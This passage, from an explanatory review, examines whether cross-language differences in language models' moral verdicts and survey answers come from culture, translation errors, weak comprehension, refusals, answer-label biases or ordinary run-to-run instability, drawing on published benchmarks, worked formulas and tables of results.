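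*GYROval* notes that the political scientist Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of values from the World Values Survey, rejects the requirement that comparisons wait for full invariance. Another analysis found that only the "pro-choice" part of that index was equivalent across countries. If researchers applied the requirement to people, they would have to abandon many of the human benchmarks they now use to judge models.

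### Why the tests don't suit a single model

All of these tests rely on differences between people. Researchers estimate a loading by checking whether people who are more permissive on other questions are also more permissive on this one. A single model has no such range of attitudes. If it answers an item 100 times, the replies differ because it picks words partly at random, so researchers can't use those differences to infer how a more permissive respondent would answer.

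Correlations between answers usually can't be calculated because the replies can't be paired. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, for example, asked every question in a separate conversation, which stops one answer from influencing the next but also means that no particular answer about divorce belongs with any particular answer about casual sex.

Treating many models as if they were many people solves this but creates another problem. *GYROval* cites a test of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires, which include statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I am tidy" and "I am messy". People who agree more with one kind of statement agree less with the other (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). The questionnaires therefore mostly measured how readily a model agrees. Invariance tests would fail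 on such answers even with perfect translations.

Sampling wordings makes more sense than sampling respondents. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates three sources of variation in a model's survey answers: randomness between runs, sensitivity to how the prompt is phrased, and the remaining cultural signal. For a large share of model-question pairs, the answers were too unreliable to support any claim about culture. The same approach would work for translation. A researcher could write five versions of an item in each language and treat a gap between languages as real only if it is clearly larger than the differences among the versions within each language.

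Few studies do this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores differed by 5 to 20% between translated versions of the same item. Because each language had only one version, that figure combines the effect of the wording with every other effect of changing language.

### How much damage translation errors do

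Thellmann and colleagues measured how translation errors affect AI models' performance on questions that have correct answers. They took tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages, and had several AI models mark the translation errors. They then compared the marked errors with the results of eight other models, controlling for whether each model had answered the English original correctly and for problems in the English itself.

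Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation had at least one error. Among questions that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. When GPT-5.2 marked the translation errors, 63% of the translated answers came from items with an error, and the estimated drop was 6.76 points. Multiplying that share by the drop gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, because the errors lowered all their scores by similar amounts.

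These are correlations, and a passage that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand in the new language. The error marking was also imperfect, since GPT-5.2 only partly agreed with professional translators about where the errors were. Still, the result held whichever AI model marked the errors.

The 4.3 points don't carry over directly to moral judgments. An error in an arithmetic question can usually only lower the score, but an error in a dilemma can make someone look better or worse. If errors push judgments in both directions, they raise the flip rate and leave the net shift near zero. The answer to a finely balanced dilemma may also depend on a single word that would make no difference to a chemistry question.

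Skórski offers some evidence that translation preserves moral content. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Human annotators had already labelled the posts for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The average embedding similarity between original and translation was 0.89. Unrelated pairs score about 0.30, and a score of 0.80 usually counts as strong equivalence.

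He then trained simple classifiers to recognise the five labels in each language. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen post with the label above a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The Polish classifiers typically scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. For the care label in the Reddit posts, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish.

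Authority had the largest gaps. Skórski attributes them to real differences in how Poles talk about authority, but that seems unlikely because the Polish posts are translations of English ones. More probably, the translation lost something or the software handles Polish less well.

A more basic limit is that the Polish posts kept their English labels, with no new judgments from Polish speakers. The study shows that a post about loyalty is still recognisably about loyalty after translation, but it can't show that the behaviour in the post seems equally bad. A post with the coarse translation of "sleeping with her" would probably keep its label, but readers could still sympathise less with the man.

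### Adapting dilemmas instead of translating them

Even a perfect translation can leave a dilemma set in another culture. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, argue that a story about Thanksgiving or the American burger chain Wendy's keeps its American assumptions when translated into Korean or Hindi. A model that applies American norms to such a story may therefore be responding sensibly to its setting.

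Their alternative is a benchmark called MCLASH. They started with 345 long English dilemmas and had the model Qwen3-32B adapt them for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, replacing names, companies, customs and currencies while keeping the values in conflict. In Korean, for example, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao. Native speakers then revised the stories using a detailed checklist, and the researchers translated them back into English to look for remaining American details. They discarded dilemmas that didn't suit the culture or that the model had adapted badly, which left only 264 of the 345 in Chinese but 330 in Malay.

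Those losses suggest that quite a few American dilemmas don't work well in other cultures. But Lee and colleagues did not give the same models a translated and an adapted version of each dilemma, so they haven't shown that translation leads to wrong conclusions about other cultures, or how often. The correct answers also don't come from local people. Each dilemma includes a character with stated priorities, and the model has to work out what that character would find acceptable. This tests whether a model can follow someone's reasoning in Hindi, but it provides little evidence about whether the model judges as Hindi speakers do.

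Adaptation also makes the items less comparable across languages. One example in the checklist turns a story about racism against Black people into one about discrimination against ethnic minorities. A model might judge the two stories differently even if both were in English. So adapted items are better for studying how a model handles realistic dilemmas in each language, while translated items are better for isolating the effect of the language, if someone has checked the wording.

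### Which gaps translation can explain

Translation errors matter most in short questions about attitudes. A three-word item such as "Having casual sex" has no context to clarify a poorly translated word, so the wording could account for the entire gap between answers in two languages. Errors matter less in a long story, because a reader who meets one odd verb in a 600-word account of a family dispute still knows who did what to whom.

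Averaging over many items helps when the translation errors are unrelated, because some make the act sound worse and others better. It doesn't help with errors in the parts of the prompt that every item shares. If a translation renders "wrong" as "false" in the instructions, or makes the top of the scale sound more extreme, every answer may shift in the same direction, and the result will look like a consistent difference in values.

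But all the models in an experiment usually read the same translation, which limits what the translation can explain. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 judge the same Reddit disputes. In Chinese, DeepSeek's share of guilty verdicts fell by 12 percentage points while Claude's rose by two. If the Chinese stories had made people sound more innocent, both shares should have fallen. The models could have read an ambiguous phrase differently, but that would have to happen often, and mostly in one direction, to produce a gap of that size. Translation is a better explanation for some of the individual flips than for DeepSeek's overall leniency in Chinese.

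The 0 to 100 ratings from March 2026 are much more vulnerable to translation errors, since each topic was only a word or two. One badly chosen Arabic word could explain the low score for abortion or for homosexuality. It is harder for translation to explain why both scores fell along with the one for premarital sex, unless the words for all three happened to be harsh or the Arabic instructions changed what the scores meant.

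## The competence explanation: the model understands some languages less well

A model can misread a dilemma even when the translation is perfect. If it learned mostly from English, it may miss a "not" in a Hindi sentence or mix up which brother borrowed the money. It then judges a slightly different story or falls back on whatever answer it tends to give when it doesn't understand. On this explanation, the model has the same moral standards in every language, and its verdicts differ because of comprehension mistakes.

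### What mistakes should look like

Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the dilemmas in some language. Of those, it calls a share *j* wrong, and *j* is the same in every language. It can't make sense of the rest, so it calls them wrong with a fixed probability *d*, its default. Its overall share of "wrong" verdicts is then:

*P* = *u* × *j* + (1 − *u*) × *d*

If the model understands everything in English, its English share is simply *j*, and the gap between the two languages is:

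*P* − *j* = (1 − *u*) × (*d* − *j*)

Misunderstanding therefore pulls every verdict towards the default. If the default is a random guess, the model more often excuses acts in Hindi that it nearly always condemns in English, and more often condemns acts that it nearly always excuses in English. On a rating scale, the Hindi scores cluster around the middle.

If a model guesses when it misunderstands a question, its judgments should differ most between languages on the clearest moral cases, because those judgments are furthest from chance. Cultural conditioning predicts larger differences on contested questions, since Hindi and English speakers agree about cruelty to children but disagree about premarital sex. The competence explanation also predicts noisier answers in low-resource languages, so rewording a question should change a model's answer more often in Swahili than in English. These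 gaps between languages should shrink as models get better at understanding them.

However, a model may favour one answer when it is unsure, instead of guessing at random. If that answer were "wrong", the model would look conservative in Hindi on every topic. We could still distinguish this from conservatism, because the model would also judge harmless acts more harshly, such as lending a neighbour a ladder.

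### Two tests from 2024

The early evidence comes from models that are now old. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning progresses from self-interest, through respect for rules, to abstract principles such as justice. The test-taker reads a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, gives a verdict, and ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. The four earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, in order of rank. The P-score is the total earned by considerations of principle, on a scale from 0 to 100. If three of the 12 considerations were principled, someone choosing at random would average 25.

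Another test by the same four researchers better separates mistakes from values because the prompt specifies which value to apply. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) uses four dilemmas. In one, Monica has to decide whether to make her friend Aisha first author of a paper, although Monica did most of the work. The prompt adds a policy, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the model must give the verdict that follows from it. The policies come in opposing pairs, so a model that gives the same verdict regardless of the policy should get about half right.

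| Prompt language | P-score, GPT-4 | P-score, ChatGPT | Correct under the policy, GPT-4 | Correct under the policy, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 93% | 78% |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 88% | 63% |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 87% | 70% |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 70% | 61% |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 72% | 41% |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | 63% | 51% |

Hindi and Swahili generally did worst, as the competence explanation predicts. ChatGPT's P-score in Hindi was no better than random choices would have earned.

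The P-scores are the weaker evidence. A person who understands the dilemmas but cares more about rules than abstract rights still gets a low score. Khandelwal and colleagues also used Google Translate to translate the replies back into English before scoring them, which could have introduced errors. And ChatGPT may have given very few usable replies in Hindi. It had 48 attempts at each dilemma, yet its averages include exactly 10, 20, 30 and 40, which would be unlikely if all 48 replies had been scored.

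GPT-4's verdicts on the dilemmas fit the competence explanation less well. Its P-score was nearly as high in Russian as in English, but its Russian verdicts were among the least like its English ones. A model that is weak in a language may also give verdicts closer to its English ones than a fluent model would. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that models may in effect translate a Swahili dilemma into English, judge it there and translate the verdict back, in which case poor competence would hide a cultural difference. Llama 2 sometimes replied to Swahili prompts in English.

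Agarwal and colleagues' accuracy figures are harder to explain by culture, because the policy specifies which value takes priority. The researchers also recorded which verdict each model preferred without a policy, then measured two kinds of failure. "Bias" is how often a model kept that verdict when the policy required the opposite, and "confusion" is how often it abandoned that verdict when the policy supported it. A model with a strong preference should show a lot of bias and little confusion, while one that misunderstands the story should show both. Llama 2 had the highest confusion rate and GPT-4 the lowest.

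A model may also show high bias because it fails to understand the policy and repeats its usual answer, so high bias doesn't prove that the model holds a value. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the differences reflected culture or poor performance. GPT-4's score in Chinese was low, slightly below its score in Swahili, which suggests that the amount of training text isn't the only factor.

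### A suspiciously low score in Hindi

Newer models seem to show an even larger gap. Farid and colleagues tested 13 downloadable models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, on a benchmark called UniMoral. The models chose between two actions, and their choices were compared with those of people who had answered in the same language. The average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If Hindi prompts led the models to apply Hindi speakers' values, their choices should have matched those of Hindi speakers more closely.

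Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain this, because they take both the dilemmas and the judgments to be native to each language, but only the judgments are. Kumar and Jurgens, who created UniMoral (*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, 2025), had a Llama model write or rephrase the dilemmas in English, then translated them by machine into the other five languages and checked the translations by hand.

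The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine two measures for each possible answer. Precision is the share of the model's uses of an answer that match people's choices. Recall is the share of people's uses of that answer that the model also chose. The F1 score for the answer is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for both answers, weighting each by how often people chose that answer. If people split evenly between the two actions, a model that answers at random scores about 0.5, while a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, because its F1 is 0.67 for that answer and 0 for the other.

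The Hindi average is therefore about what a model would score by giving the same answer to every dilemma. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less, including two that scored only 0.13. But Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.79 and 0.70, about the same as in English.

Kumar and Jurgens found that people chose the two actions almost equally often. A model that always chose the same action would score 0.13 only if people preferred that action in just 29% of the dilemmas.

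Disagreement among the people is a more serious problem, because only three judged each dilemma. If 60% of Hindi speakers prefer an action, a majority of three chosen at random will prefer it only 65% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the majority view of Hindi speakers would miss about a third of the answers to such dilemmas. But this noise would pull scores towards 0.5, not far below it, and Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.79 shows that the Hindi answers are predictable.

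The most likely cause is that the researchers' software couldn't read some replies. The models had to reply in a strict format, with the verdict as a number, and one example that Farid and colleagues published has no readable verdict in Hindi. If they counted unreadable replies as wrong, a model that would otherwise score 0.75 would drop to 0.5 with half its replies unreadable, and to about 0.14 with nine in ten unreadable. Farid and colleagues don't say how many replies were unreadable or how they scored them.

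Results for individual models also suggest that the format matters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.34 in Hindi on UniMoral. On other Hindi tests in the same study, it scored 0.93 for questions about justice and 0.13 for questions about duties. A model that can't read Hindi would not score 0.93, so something about the prompt probably mattered. Google's Gemma 4 models scored lower on UniMoral in Arabic as they got bigger, from 0.67 for the smallest to 0.13 for the largest, although larger models are unlikely to understand Arabic less well.

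Farid and colleagues also tested the models on dilemmas written and judged in Chinese, which they translated into the other languages. They report that Russian scored highest, at 0.51, and that English also beat Chinese, but averaging their scores for the individual models puts English first, at 0.52, followed by Russian at 0.51 and Chinese at 0.46. If the right answers were evenly split, these averages are close to what guessing would give, so they can't tell us much about which language helps the models. That would make them weak evidence against the cultural explanation, even though the Chinese prompts gave the models no advantage in matching Chinese judgments.

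### Larger models make fewer obvious mistakes

The same study has better evidence for the competence explanation in its simplest task. The model reads a short first-person story and decides whether the action in it was clearly wrong. These are the weighted F1 scores for the four sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Parameters | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
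| 9 billion | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 27 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The Hindi gap shrinks from 0.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.06 in a larger one, while the English score hardly changes. Cultural conditioning would not make the smaller model get so many clear cases wrong in Hindi, or make the gap almost disappear in the larger one. Some of the improvement may come from following the answer format more reliably, which is also competence but doesn't involve understanding the dilemma.

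Averaged over all the tests, the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some smaller ones. The gap between languages therefore seems to depend on how the developer trained the model, as well as on its size.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

If competence matters, models' moral judgments should resemble those of human speakers less in languages the models handle less well. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested this on 19 models, none of them recent, in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. In their dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in age, sex, fitness, social status, number or species. They used Google Translate to translate 460 English dilemmas into all the other languages, and took the human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with about 40 million responses.

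For each language, the researchers calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, the young over the old and so on. This gave six numbers between 0 and 1, which they compared with the six human numbers:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences)

Misalignment was practically uncorrelated with how many people speak a language. The correlation coefficients for the 19 models ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model, was further from human choices in English (0.58) than in Luxembourgish (0.37).

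This is weak evidence against a simple version of the competence explanation. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hausa, for example, has more speakers than Dutch but far less text online. A model can also get a better misalignment score by not understanding the dilemma. Suppose people spare women over men 55% of the time. A model that understands the dilemma and always spares the woman is 45 points away from them, while one that chooses at random is only 5 points away. GPT-4o Mini was the least aligned of the 19 models largely because it made the same choice nearly every time.

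Llama 3.1 70B's choices between humans and pets are more telling. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by how the model answered. In three groups it always spared the humans, but in the fourth it sometimes spared the pets. That fourth group includes Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Yoruba, and most of the others in it are also low-resource languages. It seems much more likely that the model misread some of these dilemmas than that its answers reflect an unusual regard for pets among, say, Somali speakers. The grouping doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, though, since it includes Dutch but not Swahili or Zulu.

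Bad translation could have had the same effect in some of these languages. The Amharic translations scored only 2 out of 5 for accuracy, although from a single rater. The Yoruba translations scored 4.29 from three raters, so bad translation is a less convincing explanation there.

Jin and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas five times in each of 14 languages, using two Llama 3 models. Two wordings in the same language led to different choices about 19% of the time. If the competence explanation is right, this figure should be higher in Yoruba or Khmer than in English, but the published average combines all the languages, so it can't be used to test this.

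### How to separate competence from values

The most direct control is to ask the model about the facts of the dilemma in the language the dilemma is written in. For the Reddit story about the pregnant girlfriend, a researcher could ask who wants the paternity test and what the parents will do if she refuses, then compare verdicts only on dilemmas where the model answered these questions correctly in both languages. If the gap between the verdicts in the two languages disappears, misunderstanding probably caused it.

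Researchers should ask the comprehension questions in a separate conversation, because the questions could draw the model's attention to details it would otherwise have missed. They also can't catch every misunderstanding, since a model may know who did what and still miss that a remark was sarcastic. The dilemmas that pass the check may be easier or less controversial than the ones it removes, so researchers should also measure how much the model's English judgments differ between the two sets.

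Anchor items are acts that hardly anyone disagrees about. They need to include harmless acts as well as terrible ones, because a model that answers "wrong" to everything would do perfectly on a list of atrocities. With both, a researcher can estimate how much a model understands. In the formula above, *j* is 1 for clearly wrong acts and 0 for harmless ones:

share of clearly wrong acts condemned = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *d*

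share of harmless acts condemned = (1 − *u*) × *d*

Suppose that in Hindi a model condemns 90% of the clearly wrong acts and 20% of the harmless ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *u*, the share of items the model understands, which is about 70% here. When it doesn't understand an item, it answers "wrong" about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the model condemns 40% of a set of controversial dilemmas in English. Misunderstanding alone would raise that to 48% in Hindi (0.7 × 40% + 20%). A real Hindi figure of 65% would therefore leave 17 percentage points for culture to explain, while a figure of 48% would leave none. The anchors have to be about as long and complicated as the dilemmas, or the estimate of how well the model understands the dilemmas will be too high.

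Comparing several sizes of one model is another check, because a gap caused by misunderstanding should shrink as the anchor scores improve. But a larger model may also have learned more about local norms, so cultural conditioning could widen the gap. The overall gap might then stay the same even though misunderstanding has decreased.

### Fluent models still change their verdicts

The main objection to the competence explanation is that models fluent in both English and Chinese also give different verdicts in the two languages, as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did on the Reddit disputes.

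A supporter of the competence explanation can reply that a model could write excellent Chinese and still miss a hint that any Chinese reader would catch. Many of the Reddit disputes are close calls, so a small misreading might change the verdict. This could explain some of Claude's flips, which largely cancelled out.

The competence explanation works much less well for DeepSeek's drop from 43.4% guilty verdicts in English to 31.3% in Chinese. Even if DeepSeek understood every English story and excused everyone whenever it misunderstood a Chinese one, the assumption most favourable to this explanation, it would have to misunderstand 28% of the Chinese stories to produce that drop. That is hard to believe, because a Chinese company trained DeepSeek on a great deal of Chinese text. If DeepSeek instead chose verdicts at random when it misunderstood, misunderstanding could not explain the drop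 at all, because it would push the share of guilty verdicts up towards 50%.

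## Refusals, answer formats and ordinary instability

Culture, translation and competence can affect how a model judges a dilemma, or whether it is judging the same dilemma in both languages. But researchers have to infer that judgment from the model's reply, which they or their software turn into a verdict or a number, and the prompt language can affect this step too. A model may decline to answer more often in Persian than in English, or lean towards the first option in Korean. Some verdicts would also change even if the language stayed the same, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

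### How often models decline in each language

The most detailed count covers ten models that were popular in late 2024 and are old by now. For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, researchers asked them 63 survey questions in 11 languages and got a valid reply 93.5% of the time. These are the rates for four of the models when the prompt told them to reply "from the perspective of a human":

| Prompt language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
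|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 91% | over 99% | 100% |
| Japanese | 96% | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Russian | 38% | 78% | 73% | 100% |
| Chinese | 42% | 70% | 92% | 91% |
| Hindi | 100% | 64% | 96% | 88% |
| Persian | 96% | 36% | 72% | 89% |

When the prompt didn't mention a perspective, GPT-4 gave a valid reply only 55% of the time, averaged over all the languages. Other models rarely gave invalid replies, and Alibaba's Qwen never did.

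Some of the invalid replies were refusals, where a model replied that it had no personal values or avoided a topic such as suicide. In others, the model misread the question or gave a clear opinion that didn't fit the scale. Questions about national pride and abortion got the fewest valid replies.

Poor understanding can't be the whole reason, since GPT-3.5 answered every question in Hindi but only 68% in English. A model may learn to decline mainly from English examples and then do so unevenly in other languages. Consistent with this, *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) found that models refused more often when statements on topics such as immigration and LGBTQI rights were in English or in translation. GPT-4's low answer rate in Persian doesn't fit this explanation, however.

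Tuning a model in one language can also affect how often it gives valid replies in another. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tuned models towards left-wing and right-wing views using only English text. Before the tuning, at least 95% of replies were valid in each of the five languages tested. Afterwards, the share in French fell by more than ten percentage points, perhaps because the models refused more often or replied in English.

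Refusals have become rarer in some recent tests, but a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one model in one language. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), six models refused to rate the behaviour in short moral stories about 670 times, or 1.29% of the time. The plan called for 780 replies from each model in each language, so if all the refusals came from one model in one language, they would remove most of its replies in that language.

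Something similar happened in the small test from March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi, but those refusals were only 6% of the test's 320 replies. Twenty refusals out of 20 suggest that the model would refuse that prompt at least 86% of the time. But every attempt used the same Hindi prompt, and the model might have answered a differently worded one. Because of the refusals, Sonnet's fairly low variation between languages is based on three languages at most.

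*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports larger and stranger differences. Barmettler gave nine leading models official material on 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Given only a short summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in German and 54% in Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 regular speakers. With the full official text, its refusal rate fell to 13%. Grok 4.20, by contrast, mostly refused longer prompts, including 50 to 73% of those in French and 22 to 27% of those in German. It refused fewer than 9% of all other prompts.

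Barmettler counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some of these supposed refusals may have contained a vote. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), many apparent refusals to judge moral dilemmas were replies in the wrong format, and many models answered every dilemma within one or two attempts. Repeating the question makes sense when the format was wrong. But if the model did refuse, repeating the question until it answers collects verdicts only from the occasions when it didn't refuse, and those verdicts may not be typical.

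### What the missing answers could hide

Most researchers leave invalid replies out and compare the rest. Suppose a model calls an act permissible in 620 of 1,000 English replies. In another language it gives 880 answers, of which 480 are "permissible", and refuses 120 times. The gap among the answers is 7.5 percentage points, but the refusals could hide a smaller or larger one:

| If the 120 refusals had been answers | "Permissible" in the other language | Gap from English (62%) |
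|---|---|---|
| All "permissible" | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 2 points |
| Split like the other answers | 54.5% | 7.5 points |
| All "not permissible" | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 14 points |

If a model refuses a share *r* of prompts and a share *p* of its answers are "permissible", the share of "permissible" answers had it never refused lies between (1 − *r*) × *p* and (1 − *r*) × *p* + *r*. This range is as wide as the refusal rate, and refusals in English would add to the uncertainty.

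In this example, the other language comes out stricter however the model would have answered the questions it refused. But a gap of 2 points between two sets of 1,000 replies could easily be due to chance, and with 20 more refusals it might have been zero.

Refusals alone can't explain the gap between German and Romansh in Mistral Large, one of Barmettler's nine models. It voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh prompts, which leaves about 28 votes. If every refusal had been a no, its yes share in Romansh would be about 48%, 31 points higher than in German. However, a model trained on very little Romansh may have misunderstood the proposals.

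When refusals are very common, the range of possible averages is too wide to be useful. GPT-4 gave no valid reply to 64% of the Persian prompts, so its true Persian average could lie anywhere within nearly six points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Hindi scores could have taken any possible value.

A researcher can narrow the range by comparing only the dilemmas that a model answered in both languages. But models refuse most often on contested subjects such as abortion, where cultural conditioning should produce the largest gaps. Leaving out those dilemmas could hide a real cultural difference.

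The calculation also assumes that every refusal hides a verdict. A model may have no settled view, or its developer may have decided that it shouldn't take sides. It is therefore best to report refusals as a separate result before estimating what they might hide.

### Answering as an AI or as a person

Many survey questions are about the respondent's own life, so a model's answer can depend on whether it replies as a human or as an AI. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, models that were not given a perspective sometimes replied as humans and sometimes as AI systems. When asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose 1 ("very important") and sometimes chose 4 ("not at all important") with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure.

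Suppose a model gives the AI's answer 10% of the time in English and 50% of the time in German (both figures are invented). Its averages on a four-point scale would be 1.3 and 2.5. That looks like a large cultural difference, and a researcher might try to explain why Germans care less about free time.

The researchers excluded all replies without a stated perspective from their comparisons with people, and they point out that most earlier studies had asked their questions without stating one. This is less of a problem for questions about someone else's behaviour, because "Was she wrong to leave?" means much the same whoever is answering. The questionnaire Aksoy used is more vulnerable because it asks models how well moral statements describe them.

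Telling the model to reply as a human mostly solves this, but it changes the task. The model may now predict what a typical person would say, which may differ from the judgment it would give a user who asked for one.

### Favourite options and safe answers

Some models favour an answer because of its label or position. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment with self-driving-car dilemmas like those Jin and colleagues used. Llama 2, a 2023 model, had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" changed its preferences, often reversing them, and so did swapping the labels between the two outcomes.

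In the earlier experiment, some groups of people also appeared more often under one label than the other. A model that tended to pick "Case 1" regardless of its content could therefore appear to favor the elderly, for example. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, they found that some models were choosing at random on several comparisons.

Translating a dilemma also translates its answer labels, which can change how often a model picks the first option. A model whose choices don't depend on age might still pick the first option 60% of the time in English and 50% in Korean. If saving the young is always the first option, the model will seem to favour them by 10 percentage points more in English. Presenting each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results removes this difference.

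"Yes" and "no" can work like labels too. In Barmettler's test, Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to 94% of the referendums in Italian and 54% in French. The proposals included both progressive and conservative ones, so a model that accepts nearly all of them isn't following any political programme. In German, Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. Barmettler sees this as an aversion to change, but a habit of answering *Nein* would produce the same results. Rewording some proposals so that "yes" means keeping things as they are would distinguish the two explanations.

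On a rating scale, the safe answer is often near the middle. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, asked three small models survey questions directly, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. Llama refused 10% of the time when told to answer as a person from a particular country, and 30% when given a more detailed profile. If a model gives safe answers more often in one language, it will look more moderate in that language.

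Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done something similar in March 2026. Its nearly uniform scores in the other languages and its refusals in Hindi could both come from a tendency to avoid rating such topics in any language. If so, the Hindi refusals would be weak evidence of attitudes in Hindi text. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Dang and colleagues avoided the problem by turning each survey question into a dilemma with two options. They then measured the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" before it wrote anything. This method always produces a result, but the option it favors may not match the answer a user would see. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research in which such probabilities disagreed with some models' written answers more than half the time.

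### How often verdicts change within English

The best measurements of the same-language baseline, which any language effect has to exceed, come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum that Li and colleagues also used, kept everything in English, and asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 who was at fault. There were five possible verdicts, including "everyone" and "no one". These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

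| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| Story retold in the first person without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Story retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate message that sets up the task | 22.5% |
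| No instructions, with another model inferring the verdict | 55.0% |

Tiny edits changed the verdicts no more than repeating the prompt did, but retelling the story changed them a lot. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that all kept the original conflict. Verdicts on close calls were the least stable. When the stories were edited, verdicts of "no one at fault" changed 54% of the time, while verdicts against the other person changed 9% of the time. A baseline should therefore use the same dilemmas as the language comparison.

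The retellings matter most here because a translation is also a retelling. A Reddit post translated into Chinese loses the forum's slang and some of its tone, much as the first-person retelling did in English. That retelling changed 21.3% of verdicts. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, switching from English to Chinese changed 15.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts and 17.4% of DeepSeek-R1's. In a separate test by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, DeepSeek-R1 changed 18.7% of its verdicts although the text stayed in English.

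These figures aren't quite comparable, because five possible verdicts give more ways for an answer to change, and 42% of the changes that followed edits to the stories didn't alter whether the narrator was to blame. Allowing for that, the first-person retelling would change the verdict on the narrator's guilt in roughly 12% of disputes. Switching to Chinese may add a few percentage points, but most of the flips could have happened in English.

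The net shift is a better guide, because random flips tend to cancel out. If a model finds a narrator guilty with probability *p* each time, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. A change from guilty to innocent is exactly as likely as the reverse. Over *n* disputes with a flip rate of *f*, chance typically produces a net shift of about:

√(*f* / *n*)

For the 847 disputes that Li and colleagues used, chance would typically produce a shift of about 1.4 percentage points in either model. Claude's shift of 2 points could easily be chance. DeepSeek's drop of 12 points is more than eight times the typical chance shift.

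Randomness can't explain DeepSeek's leniency in Chinese, but a change in presentation might, because some such changes shift verdicts in one direction. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no instructions, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. If something in a Chinese prompt makes a model act more like an adviser than a judge, the model will look more forgiving.

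Few researchers have measured baseline instability in more than one language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, repeated replies matched the most common answer 87% of the time, and this rate hardly varied with the prompt language. That doesn't support the competence explanation, which predicts noisier answers in languages a model handles less well. But the repetitions used the same wording, and a model can misread a sentence the same way every time and still answer consistently.

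### Language effects without refusals or answer scales

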